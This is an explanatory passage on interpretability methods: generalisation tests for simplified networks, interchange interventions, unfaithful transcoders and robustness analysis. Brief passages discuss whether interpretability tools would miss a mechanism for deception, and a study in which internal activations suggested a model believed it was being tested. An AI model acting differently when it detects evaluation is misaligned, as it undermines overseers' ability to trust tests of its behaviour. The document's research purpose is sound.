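- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It requires no data.

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on structures seen in training. On unseen structures, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost perfect. Simplifying the model by clustering produced a similar gap. Anyone who relied on either simplification would have underestimated how well the original model handles new structures.

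One-hot attention matched the original network well on both seen and unseen structures, but at unseen depths it was slightly more accurate. The original network often gave the most attention to the correct bracket and still made a mistake, apparently because it also gave too much attention to other brackets. One-hot attention ignores those other brackets, so it makes the network look more reliable than it is.

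### What a dropped dimension can carry

A simplification can lose something the network needs, as in this invented example. Suppose a network represents each depth with two numbers. The first is 1 for odd depths and −1 for even depths. The second is −0.5 for depths 1 and 2, and 0.5 for depths 3 and 4. When two positions have equal scores, the network selects the later one.

A researcher fits her simplification to strings with brackets nested at most two deep. The second number is always −0.5 in these strings, so she drops it without losing any information. Odd means depth 1 and even means depth 2, which is enough to find the right bracket every time.

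She then tries the unfinished string `([{}]`. Only the round bracket is still open, so the next symbol should be `)`. The current depth is 1, which gives a query of (1, −0.5).

| Opening bracket | Depth | Key | Score with both numbers | Score with the first only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | (1, −0.5) | 1.25 | 1 |
| `[` | 2 | (−1, −0.5) | −0.75 | −1 |
| `{` | 3 | (1, 0.5) | 0.75 | 1 |

The full network selects the round bracket. In the simplified model, the round and curly brackets tie, and the tie goes to the curly one because it comes later, so the model wrongly predicts `}`.

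Friedman and colleagues found similar errors. On unseen structures, the simplified models tended to attend to positions an even number of places away from the right one. They preserved whether a depth was odd or even but lost some of the finer information about depth. An eight-dimensional version also failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. The researchers suggest that the network may use extra directions for deeper brackets, which the simplification drops because it was built using only shallower ones. This explanation is tentative because they did not work out how the first layer produces these directions.

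### Completing computer code

The same researchers trained larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads, to predict the next character in about 202,000 Java functions. They simplified one head at a time with singular value decomposition, then compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's wherever the original was correct. The two consistently agreed more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP or Go. The difference was statistically significant, although it came from only three trained models.

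Deeper nesting in Java produced no noticeable gap, unlike in the bracket task. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so the network can still predict correctly when one head is less precise.

The gap also depended on what the network was predicting. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and help copy what followed it.

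The researchers think "algorithmic" predictions like these depend on using one feature precisely, whereas several nearby clues can help predict a space or a common word. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by varying the number of clues while keeping everything else the same.

They also found no noticeable gap when a network that translates instructions into commands had to use a familiar verb in new combinations, but they found a small but consistent gap when the commands were longer than those in training. An unfamiliar test set doesn't always expose a difference, so researchers have to check each kind of change separately.

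### Why simple features dominate

Fitting the simplified model to more varied data could reduce these gaps but may not be enough. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) showed that a network can represent a feature weakly even when it uses that feature perfectly.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to report two features of a set of 32 inputs, each either 0 or 1. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both without error on new examples, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last internal layer and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the two largest principal components showed two clear clusters for the easy feature and almost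 no trace of the hard one.

A simplified model could therefore reproduce 95% of the variance and lose the hard feature completely. It would then do no better than a coin toss on half of the network's task. More fitting data of the same kind would not help, because the data already contained both features.

The difference arises partly because the network learned the easy feature earlier. When Lampinen and colleagues trained it on the hard feature first, the difference shrank but did not disappear. A network can also compute a complicated feature in several ways, which can spread the activity over more directions. How common a feature is in the training data also matters.

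Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem with rare features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used bird photographs and found that the autoencoder did not learn a separate feature for purple underparts, which very few of the birds had. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialised autoencoders to represent rare concepts better. Rare features can be the ones that matter most for safety. Barez and colleagues warn that if researchers find no mechanism for deception in a simplified model, they cannot conclude that the original network has none.

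### Results on larger models

Researchers have since found similar failures in much larger language models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested circuits in GPT-2 and in models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The researchers wrote several versions of each task and checked whether a circuit found on one version also worked on another. In 43 of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits transferred. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did. They counted a failure only if the circuit did worse by more than they would expect from random variation in the test prompts.

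In one task, the model gets a list of objects and boxes and has to output what a particular box contains. For one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, although a person would see these as the same task. By contrast, all the circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred.

Mixing different kinds of data during fitting can hide this problem. When Rai and colleagues combined addition with the box task, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the combined circuit probably joined two different mechanisms.

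What an internal direction represents can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones on individual questions. After a short conversation in which the model agreed to give opposite answers, false answers scored higher along that direction than true ones. The direction may have been a proxy for which answer the model was expected to give.

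The researchers then added "opposite day" examples to the fitting data to find a more reliable direction. When they replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, this direction still reversed on questions related to that topic, but it continued to work reasonably well on basic science questions. Fitting the direction to more than one kind of conversation had not prevented the failure, and a test that used only science questions would have missed it.

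Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric explanation for failures of sparse autoencoders and transcoders on unfamiliar text. Such text can make a network use different directions in its activation space, while the decoder directions remain suited to the text used for training. They propose rotating the decoder towards the new directions and then refitting it, using about 2,000 unlabelled activations.

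Researchers measured how much GPT-2's prediction error changed when a transcoder's output replaced the original activations. On prompts designed to provoke invented answers, the remedy reduced this change from 0.047 to 0.0014. For an autoencoder on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the change fell only from 0.065 to 0.060. Rotation alone aligned the GPT-2 transcoder perfectly with the new directions but made its features worse at identifying what affected the output, so misalignment is not the whole explanation. Once a researcher has adapted a transcoder to a new kind of text, that text is no longer unfamiliar, and she needs another test set to find out how well the transcoder generalises.

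Sometimes a useful feature exists but the usual search does not find it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports this for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), researchers changed the language of some test prompts and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others. Classifiers that used autoencoder features often performed worse after such changes than ordinary logistic regression on the activations.

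Other evidence is more encouraging. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to predict whether a model will answer unfamiliar questions correctly. Features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour predicted this better than features chosen without regard to their effects. This supports choosing features by their effect on behaviour and not just by how much they vary.

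A successful prediction doesn't prove that the explanation behind it is right. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), researchers trained 270 models to classify strings of brackets. Attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar ones, even when the model did not rely on those patterns to carry out the rule.

### Designing the test

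A researcher should begin with the conclusion she wants to draw and name the change in inputs that could make it false. To claim that a network matches brackets by depth, she needs strings on which depth and a simpler rule give different answers, such as `([{}]`. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends tests like this, in which the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail.

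A researcher should build the test sets before fitting the simplified model, so that she cannot choose tests it happens to pass. If she changes the model after seeing the results, she needs new test data. She should also avoid changing two properties of the inputs at once. In the bracket experiment, the seen-structure strings were much shorter than the training strings, so Friedman and colleagues divided the unseen structures into short and long strings to check whether length alone explained the gap.

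The report should give the gap in both directions. Suppose she tests a network and its simplified model on 1,000 unfamiliar inputs:

| | Simplified model right | Simplified model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 700 | 150 |
| Network wrong | 100 | 50 |

The network is right 85% of the time and the simplified model 80%, but they give different answers on at least 25% of the inputs. The simplified model is wrong on 150 inputs that the network gets right, and right on 100 that the network gets wrong. The 100 mistakes it misses may matter more to someone deciding whether the network is safe to use, and the 150 successes it misses may matter more to someone checking whether the network has a dangerous ability.

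She should give the same figures for familiar inputs, because 25% disagreement on unfamiliar inputs is evidence of a generalisation gap only if the models disagree less often on familiar ones.

### The limits of any test set

No finite test set covers every possible change. One-hot attention passed the test on unseen structures but failed on unseen depths. Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they studied the retina with simple bars and grids, which could not have revealed the cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

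The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a general version of this problem in the 1940s. He defined "grue" to mean green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two statements imply different colors for emeralds examined later.

Aaronson, Lee and Li argue in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) that learning from limited data is possible if the correct rule depends on only a few features. They prove that a learned rule with few features will generalise if the old and new data overlap enough on the features used by the learned rule and the correct rule. The data can differ in any way on the other features. A researcher testing a simplified model can therefore concentrate on the features that either the model or its target uses. But she needs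 evidence about which features the target uses, and a large network may use too many for this to help much.

The objection justifies limiting a conclusion to the kinds of input tested, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests, since a single failure can show that a general claim is false. After the tests, a researcher can keep comparing the network's activations on new inputs with those used to fit the simplified model, even if she doesn't know the correct answers for the new inputs. A large change would be a reason to test again. But if she compares only averages, she could easily miss one unusual input among thousands.

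## Testing by changing the system from inside

A simplified model can match a network's output on every possible input and still not use the same steps. To find out which steps the network uses, a researcher has to change a value inside it and see what happens to the output.

### Two networks with the same outputs

A small network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is either 1 or −1. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that two inputs differ. The output is therefore true only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

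e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Neuron e is 1 if a is 1 and b is −1, and otherwise 0. Neuron f is 1 if a is −1 and b is 1, and otherwise 0. The sum e + f is therefore 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are the same, and g + h is related to c and d in the same way. The output neuron, i, is above zero (true) only if both sums are 1.

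A second network could produce the same outputs by storing the answers. Only four of the 16 possible inputs should give "true", so it needs one unit for each. The unit for (1, −1, 1, −1) computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 for that input and 0 for the other 15. The sum of the four units equals the first network's output on every input, but the second network has no separate step that compares a with b.

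### Interchange interventions

A researcher can tell these networks apart with an interchange intervention. She runs a network on one input, the base, and replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input, the source. She then lets the rest of the calculation continue and compares the output with the prediction of a simple model after the corresponding swap.

Here the simple model works out a XOR b, works out c XOR d, and checks that both are true. With (1, 1, 1, −1) as the base and (1, −1, 1, 1) as the source, the output is false for both, because a equals b in the base and c equals d in the source. If the researcher copies the value of "a XOR b" from the source into the base, both values are true, so the simple model predicts "true".

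In the first network, she matches "a XOR b" to neurons e and f together. Copying their values from the source gives e = 1 and f = 0, while g is still 1 from the base. Neuron i is then 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1, so the output is true, as predicted. In the second network, all four units are 0 on both inputs, so copying any of their values leaves the output false.

With 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, there are 256 pairs. If "a XOR b" corresponds to e and f together, the first network matches the prediction on all 256. If the researcher identifies it with e alone, f keeps its value from the base, and some of the predictions fail:

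| a and b in the base | a and b in the source | Pairs | e + f after the swap | Correct value of a XOR b | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 16 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| −1, 1 | equal | 32 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| equal | −1, 1 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| all other combinations | | 160 | correct | | 0 |

Only half the pairs in each of the first four rows give a wrong output. In most of these rows, an error about a and b matters only if c and d differ, because otherwise the output is false anyway. In the second row, a sum of 2 is enough to make the output true, so the error matters only if c and d are equal.

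In total, 48 outputs are wrong and 208 match. The share that match, called the interchange intervention accuracy, is 81%. But a researcher who changed nothing inside the network would still match the prediction on 192 pairs, or 75%. The accuracy also depends on which inputs she tests. If she never tested an input with a = −1 and b = 1, 144 pairs would remain, and e alone would match on all of them.

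### Causal abstraction

A simple model is a causal abstraction of a detailed system if interventions on one match corresponding interventions on the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this relation to say when a system such as a brain or a network carries out a given computation. In slightly simplified notation, their condition is

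τ(Run(L with I)) = Run(H with ω(I))

L is the detailed system, H is the simple model and I is an intervention on L. The function ω translates that intervention into one on H, and τ translates the resulting state of L into a state of H. The researcher should get the same answer whether she intervenes on L and translates the result, or translates the intervention and applies it to H. In the XOR network, setting e to 1 and f to 0 translates into setting "a XOR b" to true.

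*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone does not show where the network represents each variable of the simple model. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own group of neurons. Here e and f form one group, and g and h form another.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger, Icard and others had earlier studied a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both are mismatched. The obvious simple model compares the objects in each pair, then compares the results. They found no groups of neurons that corresponded to these steps, but after rotating a layer's activation space, they found directions that did.

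There are too many possible rotations to try them all, so distributed alignment search trains one, adjusting it until swaps along the chosen directions produce the predicted outputs. Because the rotation is fitted to data, researchers normally test it on new pairs.

### A transcoder that skipped a step

The XOR network comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew the mechanism and could check whether a transcoder recovered it. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features available per layer and compared it with separate transcoders for the two layers.

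The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Only eight first-layer features were in use, and they supplied the second layer's output directly. Four detected the four inputs that give "true", and the others detected cases where a equals b or c equals d. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. The separate transcoders were just as accurate, and their second-layer features read the values of e, f, g and h.

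The researchers revealed the mistake by cutting the connection between the two layers, after which the network could no longer compute the answer. Someone relying on the cross-layer transcoder would have expected the cut to do no harm, because none of its second-layer features read from the first layer.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. Suppose a transcoder has one feature for each of the network's five neurons. It has three active features on the four "true" inputs, one on the eight inputs where only one pair differs, and none on the other four. This averages (4 × 3 + 8 × 1)/16 = 1.25 active features per input. A lookup table with a feature for each of the 12 inputs that activate any neuron has one active feature on those inputs and none on the rest, which averages 0.75. Both reconstruct the network exactly, so the penalty favours the table.

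In a cross-layer transcoder, an active feature can contribute to several later layers with little or no extra penalty. Some versions of the penalty depend on the size of these contributions, but they combine all of a feature's contributions into one vector and use its length. Contributions of size 1 to each of four layers then add √4 = 2 to the penalty, whereas four separate features, each making one such contribution, would add 4.

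This does not fully explain the toy result. The trained transcoder used about two active features per input, more than the 1.25 an accurate account would need, so training had not found the sparsest solution. The researchers suggested penalizing each layer's contribution separately but had not tested this. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

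### Signs of skipped steps in language models

The researchers looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained both kinds of transcoder with about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The separate transcoders, which the researchers also trained together, had similar numbers in every layer.

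They then traced how features contributed to the most likely next token in Gemma 2 2B. Nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder, but it built up steadily through the network when they used separate transcoders. For this comparison, the researchers used transcoders that other groups had trained, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

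A concentration of features in early layers may not be an error. Several layers may build up the same feature, and it is then reasonable to describe it once, which is partly why cross-layer transcoders exist. One proposed test is to cut the interaction between the layers. The behaviour should survive if the layers merely add to the same feature, but fail if a later layer transforms an earlier result.

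Their most detailed example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The separate transcoders showed two groups of features working together, one that promotes forms of the word "sell" and another that responds to lists of present-tense verbs. The second group was active on 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and on none of 20 comparison texts. When the researchers reversed these features, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had invented.

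The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features in the cross-layer transcoder, which suggested that the model had simply memorised the phrase. The separate transcoders suggested that the model combined general knowledge of grammar with a smaller memorised correction. The steering results support the second account, because the verb-list features affect text that the model cannot have memorised. But one missing feature could be an isolated failure, as a reader of the study pointed out, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know the model's true mechanism.

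### Whether a wrong mechanism matters

Another reader objected that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. The memorising network from the start of this section fails that test. On the input (0, 0, 1.2, −1.2), the original network has g = 1.4 and i = 0.4, so it outputs true. All four memorising units are 0, so the memorising network outputs false.

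The researchers welcomed the suggestion but did not accept that faithfulness is only a matter of unfamiliar inputs. They gave the example of two programs that multiply correctly by different methods. As with the two sorting programs, no input would make their outputs differ.

The objection is reasonable for someone who will only ever run the network as it is, but less convincing for someone who plans to modify it or monitor its intermediate steps. An engineer who trusted the lookup table might remove neuron i as unnecessary, and the network would then fail on every input that should give "true". The prediction that neuron i was unnecessary would also be wrong, but no test on ordinary inputs would have caught the error because it concerns a change to the network.

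### Many explanations that pass the same test

Interventions can rule out one explanation without showing that only one other fits. Even in the XOR network, the location of "a XOR b" isn't quite unique. The values of a and b are still available after the first layer, although the second layer ignores them, so a researcher who copied a, b, e and f together at that point would also match all 256 predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, in general, more than one alignment can exist between the same network and the same simple model.

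In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass the tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute a single XOR. By removing different parts of it, they found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit.

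They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms got a perfect interchange score, and they had 159 placements between them. Someone who had thought of only one of the algorithms would have seen a perfect score and might have concluded that the network used that algorithm.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

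Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it in the network. This difference matters a lot to someone who wants to edit the network, but less to someone who wants to know what it computes. They concede that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

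One response they discuss is to accept multiple explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. An explanation would then need only to support prediction and control. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this criterion did not narrow the choice to one. A stricter response is to require researchers to test an explanation by several methods and account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

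### Unrestricted maps

An interchange test can also succeed because of the map between the network and the simple model. Rotations are a limited kind of map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs it. Their proof assumes, among other things, that each input produces different activations in every layer and that each layer can produce every possible output.

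Suppose a layer represents each of the 16 inputs to the XOR network by a different number. An unrestricted map can translate each number into two labels, one for "a XOR b" and one that identifies the whole input. After the researcher swaps the first label, the new pair may be one that never occurs in an ordinary run. The map can then translate this pair back into any unused number that makes the rest of the network give the predicted answer, so the swap appears to work even though the answer comes from the map.

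Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, and a simple model with one internal variable that records the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all, and also fitted the algorithm to small trained models that had never learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

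Flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. This limits the result, because the theorem guarantees that a matching map exists but not that a researcher could learn one that works on new inputs. For Geiger and colleagues too, whether a network carries out an algorithm depends on which class of maps is permitted, and they argue that generalisation and prediction should guide that choice. That gives researchers a useful test, but Sutter and colleagues still see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow to gain accuracy.

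### Linking two unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. The model also contains a neuron that records the subject's gender but affects nothing. A linear map can still make it seem that gender controls the verb.

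An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Let s be 1 for a masculine subject and −1 for a feminine one, and let n be positive for a singular verb and negative for a plural one. Every test sentence has a singular subject, so n starts at 1. The map describes each state by two quantities, s and n − s, which are 1 and 0 for a masculine base. When the researcher replaces s with −1 from a feminine source and leaves n − s at 0, n becomes −1 and the verb becomes plural. The verb changes because the map connects a direction that records gender with another that controls the verb, even though the network never used gender to choose the verb.

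In this example, the researcher would know something was wrong, because English verbs don't depend on gender in this way. In the paper's second case, the false explanation was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it uses a variable for carrying the one, as people do in written addition. Rotations alone could not locate this variable. A slightly more flexible linear map yielded two directions with high interchange accuracy, and swapping values along one of them raised or lowered the answer by 10.

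The researchers then removed both directions from the model, and its accuracy fell only to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. The directions could change the answer, but the model added almost as well without them. By contrast, setting e and f to zero in the XOR network makes it wrong on all four inputs that should give "true". Removal is therefore a useful second test, although a small drop in accuracy is not conclusive, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

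Researchers disagree about how much this kind of result matters. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion, in which an intervention uses a direction that normally has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature may also lie partly along such directions, and that researchers can still use the interventions to predict and control the model. Sutter and colleagues accept that using an inactive direction isn't automatically a fault. They object to combining two directions that the model uses independently, because the combined feature plays no part in the model's normal computation.

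### Steering the original model

Researchers can test an explanation drawn from a replacement model by intervening on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using a cross-layer transcoder, they found evidence that the model first identifies Texas and then recalls Austin, and that it also associates Dallas with Austin more directly. They then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

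They also tested parts of the explanation separately. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that prepare the model to name a capital. When they suppressed those capital features, the model continued with something other than a capital. They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

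Some of the agreement in such experiments is guaranteed, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer and this forces certain effects before that layer to match the transcoder's prediction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on the model's actual answers. They also warn that a chain of steps in the replacement model may not exist in the original, as the XOR network illustrates.

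Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this kind of test is partly independent of the replacement model. The original model itself produces "Sacramento", and a transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that did not occur. But the researchers still use the transcoder's features to choose what to change, so if it has no feature for an intermediate step, they may never test that step.

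An intervention can also show that an internal state matters without showing that researchers have labeled it correctly. Šekrst and Geld discuss a system that turns a model's activations into English descriptions. According to some of these descriptions, the model believed it was being tested. Steering the model and making the prompts more realistic both changed the measure of this supposed belief in the expected direction. However, a state that only tracked whether prompts looked artificial would have changed in the same way. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could compare realistic tests with genuine requests that look artificial.

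## Changing the features and fitting again

Robustness analysis changes the simplified model itself, whereas the tests so far change only the inputs or the target. The modeller lists the sets of features that a reasonable colleague might have chosen, fits a model with each set, and checks which conclusions appear every time. If a conclusion disappears when she replaces one doubtful assumption with another, it probably came from the one she replaced.

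In his 1966 paper on model building, Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

His example was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. One model had two distinct habitats and another had a continuous range of them. Both ignored genetics, so he added a third that followed a single gene with two variants. All three supported the claim.

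He contrasted this with the fragile result that species able to multiply faster have smaller populations on average. This follows from a standard growth equation, but only because a high growth rate in that equation also has the unintended effect of making an overcrowded population crash faster. Adding outside predators can reverse the result. If a habitat supports 100 animals and predators remove them at a rate of 0.2, a population with a growth rate of 0.5 settles at 60 and one with a growth rate of 1 settles at 80.

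As Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen explain, in 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt grouped this kind of check with triangulation, in which scientists test whether different ways of observing something give the same result. He thought both were ways to separate what is real from what a particular method has produced.

### The Volterra principle

*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) divides the procedure into four steps and illustrates it with predator-prey models. We can apply it to the earlier lake of pike and roach. Suppose a poison gets into the water and kills both species at a rate of 0.2. In Volterra's equations, the growth rate of the roach falls from 1 to 0.8 and the death rate of the pike rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The average number of roach (in thousands) is the pike's death rate divided by 0.02, so it rises from 25 to 35 even though the poison kills roach. The average number of pike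 (in hundreds) is the roach's growth rate divided by 0.1, so it falls from 10 to 8.

This result is called the Volterra principle. It matters to farmers because a pesticide that kills both a pest and its predators can leave farmers with more of the pest. Fishing also kills both predators and prey, and Volterra used the same reasoning to explain why predatory fish became more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing.

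Weisberg's first step is to check whether a varied group of models gives the same result. The table adds crowding among the roach, as before, and then a limit on appetite, so that a pike eats at most 50 per unit of time however many roach there are.

| Model | Roach before and after | Pike before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Volterra's equations | 25,000 → 35,000 | 1,000 → 800 |
| With crowding | 25,000 → 35,000 | 750 → 450 |
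| With crowding and limited appetite | 34,700 → 60,200 | 906 → 341 |

In all three models, the roach increase and the pike decrease, so the direction of the change is robust. The size of the change varies between models, with the fall in pike ranging from 20% to 62%.

In the second step, the modeller looks for the shared structure that produces the result. Here the predators' death rate largely controls the number of prey, and the prey's growth rate largely controls the number of predators. She can now state what Weisberg calls a robust theorem: other things being equal, if a system has this structure, a general poison will increase the prey and reduce the predators. In the third step, she says what the mathematical terms stand for in real lakes or fields.

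The last step is to find the conditions under which the connection fails. If the poison kills at a rate of 0.8, Volterra's equations still predict that the roach will increase, to 65,000. If crowding is added to the equations, they predict that the pike will die out and the roach will fall to 20,000, fewer than before the poisoning. The biologist should therefore limit the principle to poisons weak enough for some pike to survive.

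A modeler can vary more than the list of features. In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) distinguish changing a model's numbers, its structure, and its kind of representation, for example by simulating individual animals instead of writing equations for whole populations. They report that the Volterra principle holds under all three kinds of change.

### Models that share a mistake

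In 1993 Orzack and Sober objected that agreement between models is not evidence about the world. If a modeller knows that at least one of her models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But modellers usually know that all their models are false in some respect, or don't know whether any is true. Orzack and Sober argued that in those cases a shared implication may be false.

A variation on the bank example shows the problem. The score is still three times income (x2). The outsider has no data on income, but she does have car value (x1) and now also home value (x3). Each has a correlation of 0.9 with income, and they are related to each other only through income, which makes their own correlation 0.81. All three features have a variance of 1. She fits every model she can:

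| Features offered | Weight on car value | Weight on home value | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car value | 2.70 | – | 0.81 |
| Home value | – | 2.70 | 0.81 |
| Both | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.90 |

Whenever she includes car value or home value, it has a large positive weight. Someone who counted this as a robust finding would conclude that both raise the score, although neither affects it.

Collecting more proxies would make the mistake harder to notice. With ten features like these, R² would be 0.98, but income would still be missing from the list. The only sign of the mistake in the table is the drop from 2.70 to 1.49, which shows that the two features carry much of the same information.

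Britton's herd-immunity models had a similar weakness, since all of them kept people's activity levels fixed.

### Replies to the objection

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that Orzack and Sober had misread the structure of his argument. His models share a core, C, which the modeller either believes or wants to test. Each model also has a variable part (V1, V2 and so on), which the modeller adds for convenience or because it holds in some cases. If C implies the result when combined with each variable part, and these parts cover every admissible alternative, then C implies the result by itself. In practice no list of alternatives is complete, but a wider one gives more reason to think the result comes from the core.

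On this account, robustness analysis shows what follows from the core, but not whether the core is true. Levins leaves that to observation, both when the modeller chooses the core and when she tests its predictions. The outsider's core includes the false assumption that car and home value are the only features worth considering. She could not have discovered this error by refitting the model with the same two features, however many times she did it.

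Weisberg accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument holds for arbitrary sets of models. But he replies that a robust theorem is a conditional statement, and that the evidence for it is that this kind of mathematics has represented populations successfully in the past. Before applying the theorem to a particular lake, a biologist still has to show that the lake has the required structure and that nothing else interferes. Weisberg also suggests that if a sufficiently varied set of models shares a structure, the real system very likely has it too. This inference is much weaker, because modellers often use the same structure out of habit or because they have the same data.

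Other defenders argue that agreement between models would be an unlikely coincidence if their shared conclusion were false. Jaakko Kuorikoski and colleagues argued in 2010 that such agreement counts as evidence if the models' false simplifying assumptions are independent of one another. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) explains why agreement between models differs from agreement between measurements. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because a person's weight causes the readings. A lake does not cause the results of equations in this way, so even if the conclusion is true, that alone does not explain why several false models all lead to it. The models may also be less independent than they look. Harris cites work by Tim Räz, who derived the Volterra principle from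 a more general model that includes the usual ones as special cases.

Jonah Schupbach proposed in 2018 that a new method of detection is worth adding when it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results. The crowding model does something like this in the lake by ruling out the suggestion that the Volterra principle depends on unlimited food. But Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, questions whether Schupbach's account, which suits experiments, can be extended to models.

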